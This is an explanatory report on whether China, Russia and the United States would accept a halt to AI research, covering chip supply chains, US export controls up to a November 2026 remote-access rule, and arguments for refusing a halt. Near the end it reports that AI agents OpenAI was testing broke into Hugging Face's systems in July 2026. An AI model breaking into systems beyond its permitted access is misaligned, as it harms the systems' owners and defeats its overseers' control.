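# Would China and Russia Accept a Halt to AI Research? Chip Export Controls and Limits on Access as Alternatives

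## What a halt, a chip control and an access restriction each restrict

A halt is an agreement among states to stop developing artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a stated level. A pause is a halt with an end date or an end condition. Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous propose that all countries join a halt. The usual objection is that China, Russia and the United States would refuse because each would fear that the others would carry on. People also suggest two narrower measures as substitutes. An export control forbids the sale of a good to certain countries, firms or uses, or requires a license for it, and can deny a rival the chips that AI needs. An access restriction is a rule or company policy that limits who may use an AI tool while research continues.

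A halt, a chip control and an access restriction differ in more than strength, because they restrict different people at different stages of the work. A government could therefore reject one and accept another without contradicting itself.

### From chip to user

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple calculations at once. Chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American firm Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000. ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and the research institute Epoch AI both divide a chip's peak speed by the H100's. The result, given in "H100-equivalents", measures theoretical performance and ignores differences in memory and software.

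One chip does little by itself, so companies install thousands of them together in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the machines. The Chinese firm Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. It has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

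Developers train a model in such buildings by adjusting its billions of parameters, or weights, until its outputs fit a vast body of examples. Engineers measure the processing power this takes, called compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Frontier projects, which produce the most capable models of their time, need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. The trained model is a large file of numbers. Running it to answer a question also takes chips, though far fewer for any one answer. Most users reach the model over the internet, through an app or a paid connection.

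A halt restricts research and training, in the middle of this chain. Existing models stay in use and the chips stay where they are. An export control restricts hardware, at the beginning. Research in the target country remains legal but becomes slower and more expensive. An access restriction applies to users, at the end of the chain, and leaves laboratories free to build any model.

The measures also differ in how quickly they take effect. A halt would restrict research from the day it came into force. A chip control works gradually, because the chips already in a country keep running. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years. But the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, so a country that gets no new chips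 quickly falls behind the rest of the world.

Russia is a rough example of how people get around limits on users. Russian bank cards no longer work abroad, which makes it hard to pay for ChatGPT. Russians instead use cards from Kazakhstan or Armenia, gift cards and middlemen on Telegram, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the Greek newspaper To Vima.

### What people mean by a halt

The word covers at least four proposals.

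A ban on all AI research would restrict the most. It would cover university groups, small models for translation or medicine, and national projects such as GigaChat, from the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank. Every state would give up something it now has. Because a good deal of AI research needs only a few people and a modest computer, every state would also have to take much of the others' compliance on trust.

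A cap on large training runs is narrower because it would forbid only runs above a stated amount of compute. Several governments already attach duties to models above such thresholds, though a prohibition would be new. Most of the world's AI chips could continue their present work, since most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI. The cap's main weakness is that a model's ability does not follow its size very closely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this by cleaning and selecting the data. Training compute grows with size, so a threshold that looks strict in one year may allow much more capable models a few years later, unless the parties keep lowering it.

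A halt short of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, would let companies keep improving and selling their models up to some limit. At first it might not affect them at all. But the limit can't be defined by a number of computing operations, so the parties would have to agree on tests, who runs them, and what to do when the results are ambiguous.

An agreed slowdown is hardly a halt, though people often discuss it as one. Development continues at a reduced rate and the competitors stay in roughly the same order, which presumably suits the leader better than those behind.

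So whether states would accept "a halt" depends on what the halt would restrict. A government that would never close its laboratories might still agree to a ceiling that its own companies do not expect to reach for years.

### Who makes the chips

Governments that want to slow a rival's AI restrict chips first because ideas and software cross borders easily and leave little trace, while chips are expensive physical objects and very few firms can carry out each step of their manufacture. Chips and the time to run them also account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown, according to Epoch AI.

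Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia alone accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Huawei is the main Chinese designer. The design software comes largely from two other American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, as subrishastry notes in *The Countries Behind AI's Chokepoints*.

Almost none of these designers manufacture their own chips. They send the plans to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. TSMC makes the logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic, and packages it with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that supply the die with data fast enough to keep it working. This memory is the most expensive part of the chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it.

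TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to etch patterns onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds these machines, which can weigh 165 tons. Japan supplies materials and other equipment to the whole chain.

The United States shares control of the bottleneck in chip production with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, so an American export control works only to the extent that those governments and firms go along with it.

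Huawei's position illustrates how much the missing steps matter. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026. After that, Huawei must rely much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and its best mass-production process packs transistors half as densely as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. Memory is even scarcer, and with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output of compute could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

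### Where the three countries stand

The United States is far ahead in compute, though the size of its lead depends on what one counts. From customs records and production data, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by ownership instead, and puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of all China's compute, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The count most favourable to China, a survey of large chip clusters from May 2025, gave it 15% of the total and the United States about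 three-quarters, or about five times as much, according to Epoch AI. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), working from Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses so little.

The gap is wider in new production. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Adjusted for speed, the totals are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

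China is far less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. Its data centres of all kinds have a power capacity of 30.9 gigawatts, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 1.8 in Russia, according to 24hod.sk's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt*, a Slovak report from November 2026. China has about three-fifths of the American power capacity but perhaps a seventh of the American AI compute, which suggests that a lack of chips is holding it back.

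The gap between the United States and China is much smaller in models. *US vs China*, an unsigned web page that relays Stanford's figures, puts their best models 2.7 percentage points apart in March 2026, on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Together, the two countries account for nearly all the compute that has gone into frontier models, according to a chart Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's database.

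Russia's imports of the chips needed for AI development were 84% lower in 2024 than before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Wall Street Journal's analysis in To Vima, and 92% of the chips it still imported came from China and Hong Kong. Russian chip makers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030, while American firms are moving to 2-nanometre chips. Sberbank would like to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but it has to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, as Reuters reported in *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026). In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck a data centre at Sasovo that housed two of the three supercomputers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, including one that had ranked 19th in the world, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*.

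Russian accounts of how far the country lags in AI vary widely. Industry leaders put the gap at about six months, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the Russian-language version of the LM Arena leaderboard, where the best Russian model stood 25th in late 2025. In July 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, acknowledged that Russia "cannot compete with the leading American language models", although he still placed it "among the five countries in the race" (quoted in Trapnell's *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans*, 2026). Kiselev's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) describes GigaChat as a niche product, mainly for the Russian state sector.

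The consent of the United States and China therefore matters most for a cap on the largest training runs. Russia could sign while giving up almost nothing immediately, since it has nowhere near enough chips to reach such a cap. For the same reason, it could hardly cheat by racing ahead in secret. A ban on all AI research, however, would deprive Russia of its domestic models.

### Open weights and remote access

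Two practices let people get round measures that act on hardware or on users.

Publishing a model's weights limits what all three measures can do. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An access restriction on a company's app does not affect a copy on somebody's own machine. An export control can slow the training of new models in a country, but it cannot keep out models trained elsewhere, and some leading Russian models build on Chinese open-source ones. A halt would leave every model already published in circulation. The largest models still need data-centre chips to run, but the United States no longer controls the whole supply. Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of open-weight models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular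 ones and are beginning to be used to train new ones.

Remote access means renting computing power over a network from a data centre in another country. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. A Chinese developer can do the same in, say, Malaysia, without any chip crossing the Chinese border. Epoch AI explains that US export controls generally permit this, subject to limits on the end use and checks against sanctions lists. Renting gives a government more control than selling does, because a provider can cut off a customer, whereas nobody can switch off a chip after selling it. The newsletter post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and the estimates of China's compute above exclude this rented compute.

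## How US chip export controls work and how they have changed

Until November 2026, US export controls dealt mainly with shipments of chips and placed few limits on renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Instead of banning exports outright, BIS usually lists the goods, destinations, buyers and uses that require a license, and it decides on applications under a published policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses applications unless there is a special reason to grant them. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each one separately. BIS can therefore open a market by changing the review policy, without taking any chips off its list, as it did for China in January 2026.

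The controls also apply to chips that never enter the United States. BIS's foreign direct product rule covers TSMC's chips because its Taiwanese factories use American software and equipment. The chips remain covered when a foreign company builds them into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The strictest rules apply to Country Group D:5, BIS's list of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau the same way and count Hong Kong as part of China.

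### The rules of 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022, BIS began to require licenses for advanced AI chips going to China. The same rules covered goods for Chinese supercomputers and some equipment for making advanced chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*). BIS wanted to keep China from acquiring chips and supercomputers that could help modernise its military, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

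The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could both calculate above a set speed and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included connection speed because the thousands of chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. Nvidia got around the rule by slowing the connections on its best chips while keeping most of their calculating power, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

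BIS closed that route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the connection-speed test and based the controls on two other quantities.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much a chip can calculate. BIS doubles the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, because each step is two operations, then multiplies the result by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS doesn't count that.

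Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's die in square millimetres. Since 2023 a data-centre chip has needed a license if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could split a large chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and install them side by side. The H100 is far over both limits, with a density of about 19. BIS also added a "gray zone" of weaker chips below these limits, which exporters had to notify BIS about in advance.

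In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries because chips had been reaching China through third countries. The rule required a license for any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips are going. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs the same permission as its parent. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026).

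Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the rules. Its TPP was 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the gray zone would have begun for that chip. That is only 15% of the H100's TPP, but the H20 had faster memory, which matters a good deal for running a finished model.

In December 2024, BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory as a separate product through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Until then, a Chinese designer could buy memory stacks from South Korea and attach them to its own processors. According to the announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the purpose was to impair China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and AI. Earlier rules had mostly denied China finished chips, whereas this one targeted the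 chips China would make as substitutes.

### A worldwide system that never took effect

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to impose a worldwide license requirement on chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into tiers: eighteen close allies could import almost freely, embargoed countries could not, and most others had quotas. It also controlled exports of the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

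Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Chip makers and allied governments protested, and shortly before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The older controls on China stayed in place. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS issued guidance at the same time as the announcement. BIS warned companies anywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American rules. It also told them to be suspicious when a data centre trained models for Chinese customers, in case the models had uses in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covered particular uses, and ordinary commercial renting continued.

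In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales in China. The deal made a security control partly a source of government income, and it raised a legal question because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the license was worth less than Nvidia had hoped.

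In September 2025, BIS also wrote a rule to expand the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American goods, to cover the affiliates of listed companies. This would have made it harder to evade a listing by setting up a new firm. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. On 9 November 2026, a week before it announced the rule on rented chips, it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

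### The H200 and its conditions

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same TPP, BIS's measure of computing power, as the H100, but more and faster memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the threshold at which controls begin.

BIS carried out the decision on 13 January 2026 with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The chips stayed on the control list, but BIS now reviews license applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The legal text, which Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published two days later, limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is just under the first limit,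 while Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well over it.

An exporter has to meet several conditions, as Financial Express (2026) lists them:

- Sales to China must not use up production capacity that American customers need.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity that the company ships to customers in the United States for use there.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening.
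- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.

The chips therefore travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff when they arrive. Taxing the chips as imports avoids the constitutional objection to a tax on exports.

The government's stated reason for the change was almost the opposite of its reason for the first controls. In 2022, BIS argued that selling China advanced chips harmed American security. In the January 2026 rule, it found that allowing some sales was necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American firms out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

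### What was licensed and what arrived

By 11 May 2026, exporters had asked for permission to ship 3,444,160 chips and BIS had approved 879,868, just over a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would roughly equal Huawei's entire expected output for 2026, adjusted for speed.

Most of the H200s seem not to have reached Chinese data centres. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report relayed by Financial Express. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. American rules count Hong Kong as China, so the chips had already cleared US export controls, and the Chinese government was holding them up.

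China restricts imports of the H200 because it wants its technology companies to use domestic processors, and every H200 they install means one less order for Huawei. It has allowed small deliveries but withheld approval for large-scale imports. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept the chips even before Nvidia ended its shipments (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The restrictions deprive China of a lot of computing power, since the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026.

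Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. This figure covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, though some news reports treated it as revenue from the H200 alone, and Nvidia did not break it down. At about $34,000 each, the price of an H100 when it was new, $2.4 billion would pay for about 70,000 chips. So either most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were sold in other quarters, or Nvidia had not yet counted them as sold.

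On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia could afford to stop, because the $2.4 billion was a little over 2% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

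The day before Kress spoke, BIS released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". An interim final rule takes effect at once, while the agency collects comments and may still change it. This one took effect on 19 November, and the comment period runs to 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

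BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's name for AI in general since 2026.) BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual remark as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

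Such renting grew after the controls of 2022 and 2023, as demand for the best American chips fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Because renting seemed lawful, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, Chinese companies had less need to smuggle chips.

#### The threshold

Under the new rule, a company needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". These customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips.

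Twelve million divided by the H100's 15,832 is 757.96, so 758 H100s are just over the limit. The *Toaster* article makes the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

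This limit is low, at less than a hundredth of the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. A cluster of 758 H100s running for a year at 40% of peak 16-bit speed would perform about 10^25 operations, perhaps half of what it took to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power under the limit to run models for a modest number of users or to train small ones. Fewer chips will fit under the limit as they improve, because BIS set it in operations. Five racks of B200s or four racks of the newer B300s exceed it.

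BIS counts the total that all covered customers receive at one data centre, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by serving ten Chinese companies with 700 chips each. It also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share work or resources as a single whole, even if their only link is digital. Under that wording, a Chinese developer could apparently still rent small amounts from several unconnected operators, but could not easily combine them for a single training run, because sharing the work would link the data centres.

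#### Who has to check

A chip seller must now know who uses the data centres it supplies. BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its users, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. The ownership check is meant to catch Chinese companies that reorganise or spin off a foreign subsidiary. If the data centre can't or won't supply the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

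The license requirement continues to apply after the sale. An operator that starts using chips it already owns to serve Chinese customers above the threshold needs a license for the change of use, even if it had no part in importing them. BIS gave operators already doing so 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a license is also required when someone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for companies from D:5 countries. A data centre could therefore fall under the rule if a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owners used its chips to train a large model for a client in Shanghai.

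#### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. It therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting American chips there. Data centres that American operators run abroad are still covered.

BIS also exempted computing power that customers use only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning software that ranks or suggests products and content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, so ByteDance could use rented chips to choose videos for TikTok but not to run a chatbot.

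BIS reviews applications case by case, though it could have chosen a presumption of denial. How much the rule restricts will depend on BIS's decisions over the coming months. The rule allows BIS to license most of the existing business in Southeast Asia, or almost none of it.

#### Five more countries, and the chip factories

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of chips leaking from these countries unusually high. It will consider how well each government controls exports and cooperates with American investigators. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent don't need the license if the supplier tells BIS each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

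Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, where transactions among certain preapproved companies are exempt. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS also warned that if governments tolerate evasion, it might impose import restrictions or put companies on the Entity List, The Vanguard USA (2026) reports. The week before, Malaysia's trade minister had announced that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

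A Chinese company could also design its own chip and have a factory abroad make it. Since early 2025 BIS has presumed that any such advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to rebut this presumption when the designer or its parent is in China, one of the five newly controlled countries or a number of others. Manufacturers also need a license to ship such a chip anywhere if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. This affects some countries not accused of helping China. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

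#### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. The repeal removed the country tiers, the special licensing scheme for trusted data centres and the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, without which it would have little control over chips from Taiwan.

The new rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule in one respect, because its threshold is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import each year without a license. But the new rule is aimed at Chinese and other embargoed customers and the countries through which they get computing power, whereas the Biden administration wanted to ration chips for most of the world.

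### Doubts about the law, and Congress

BIS may not have the power to do all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports of goods, software and technology, and someone who rents a chip receives none of these. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes, but it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. WilmerHale's lawyers conclude that BIS went ahead without the legal change it had apparently thought it needed.

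BIS answers part of this objection by maintaining that the 2023 rule, which required a license for chips "for" a Chinese company, always covered data centres in third countries where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It invites firms that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call such claims contestable, and many operators will be surprised that BIS considers a business they thought lawful to have been illegal for three years.

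The legal doubt is greatest for operators that already hold their chips. BIS's power over the sale of new chips is much less open to question, and this gives it leverage over those operators too. A data centre in Johor that ignores the February deadline might win in court but still be unable to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

In Congress, the pressure has come mostly from members who want tighter controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed a loophole that China had used for years. He added that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of Nvidia's newest chips, but the H200 had been for sale to China since January under the administration's own policy.

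### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures to protect the country's sovereignty, security and development interests, but did not say what they would be. It made the statement the same week Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

Washington will now license an H200 for a data centre in China but may refuse one for a data centre in Malaysia that serves the same Chinese company. Beijing would rather its companies did not import the H200 at all, yet it objects when Washington restricts their access to American chips abroad. These two positions are compatible because rented chips in Malaysia helped Chinese developers without taking up the domestic market that Beijing is trying to reserve for Huawei.

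The commercial effect is hard to predict. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress said that it would have no effect on total revenue, because Nvidia has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill. Both could be right if the Jefferies estimate covers only lost sales to operators with Chinese customers, since Nvidia will sell those chips to someone else. China's loss would then be lasting, because other buyers would have taken the computing power its companies used to rent.

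### Controls on Russia

Russia faces much broader controls than China. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies required licenses for nearly all chips sent to Russia, including ordinary ones for cars and household appliances, and they refuse most applications. These controls were meant to weaken Russia's arms industry, and AI was a secondary concern. The relaxation of January 2026 applies only to users in China and Macau.

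The remote-access rule also applies to Russian companies (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). A data centre in Kazakhstan or the Emirates would need a license to rent more than 758 H100s to Yandex or Sberbank. The controls are less able to restrict the Chinese chips that Sberbank hopes to buy, at least when Chinese factories make them without TSMC's help.

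## The case that major states would refuse a halt

Many analysts expect the major powers to refuse a halt whatever its merits. Adam Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the American free-market think tank R Street, calls bans and pauses futile because "no major global power is going to preemptively tie its hands" while its adversaries advance. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives a treaty "essentially zero" chance of limiting the most advanced work in autocratic states. Both texts argue from American interests, but most of their reasons would also apply to the Chinese and Russian governments.

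### Reasons to refuse

A state with a long lead in AI might gain a military advantage that its rivals could not undo. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but describe governments' fear that AI might cancel out an enemy's nuclear deterrent, either by finding its missile submarines and mobile launchers or by running a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such systems. But a government in Moscow or Beijing that relies on nuclear weapons to deter the United States could hardly stake its security on his being right, so it would want advanced AI of its own.

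The potential economic gains from AI are also large. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. A halt would forfeit only the part of that value that better models might add, since existing models would stay in use.

Then there is the fear that a rival would continue in secret. Published budgets show only what governments admit to spending, as Thierer points out, and the Soviet Union built a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned one. Dodge and Hochberg add that a treaty would bind the two sides unequally. American courts and agencies would enforce it at home, whereas the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own people ignored it. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible",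 because the same model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. (By their own account, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of their paper and they edited it, so it is better read as argument than as evidence.)

This objection is strongest against a ban on all AI research and weaker against a cap on the largest training runs, which are harder to hide because they need so many chips. Dodge and Hochberg propose strict control of chips and cloud computing instead, but this also requires Washington to know where the chips are and who uses them. They admit that the present controls have gaps.

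Beijing has a reason to refuse a halt even if every country would observe it, because China would stay behind the United States in computing power. Russia would stay far behind both. Washington has a reason to refuse if it suspects that China would secretly break the halt, because the United States would then lose its lead. Washington would also give up further gains, since its lead in computing power is still growing.

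Dodge and Hochberg conclude that China favours arms control on AI, since it would gain if others slowed down while it sped up. They think China would sign and then cheat, whereas Thierer predicts that many nations would never agree. Branka Marijan of the Canadian peace-research group Project Ploughshares took a position between the two in C4ISRNET, soon after Britain's AI summit of November 2023. She expected China to sign only non-binding texts on its own terms, and Russia to sign nothing.

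Domestic politics also gives governments reason to refuse a halt. The costs would fall immediately on companies, investors and workers, who would know they were losing out, while the benefit would be the absence of a disaster. Thierer lists lost products, higher prices and fewer jobs among the costs of restricting a technology in advance. He also notes that the British government published a plan to speed up growth through AI on the same day in March 2023 that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause.

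Industry is divided over a halt. Rendall and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants policies "that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

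Finally, a government may not believe in the catastrophe. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of it to dismiss it as science fiction. Some researchers are sceptical too. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes that software which improves itself would turn into an autonomous, all-powerful system, and argues that a global pause is not a viable way to govern AI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Such incidents make it hard to deny that AI systems sometimes break rules, but a sceptical government can still doubt that humanity would lose control. Even a government that thinks the danger may be real will refuse a halt if it thinks a rival's lead is the greater danger.

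### The security dilemma

Realists hold that states must look after their own security because no authority above them will, so they can explain a refusal without assuming that anyone is hostile. In a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself. Its rival cannot tell whether the arms are for defence or attack, so it arms as well, and both end up less safe. Abraham and colleagues, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, explain that the dilemma is worst when the same weapons serve for both defence and attack.

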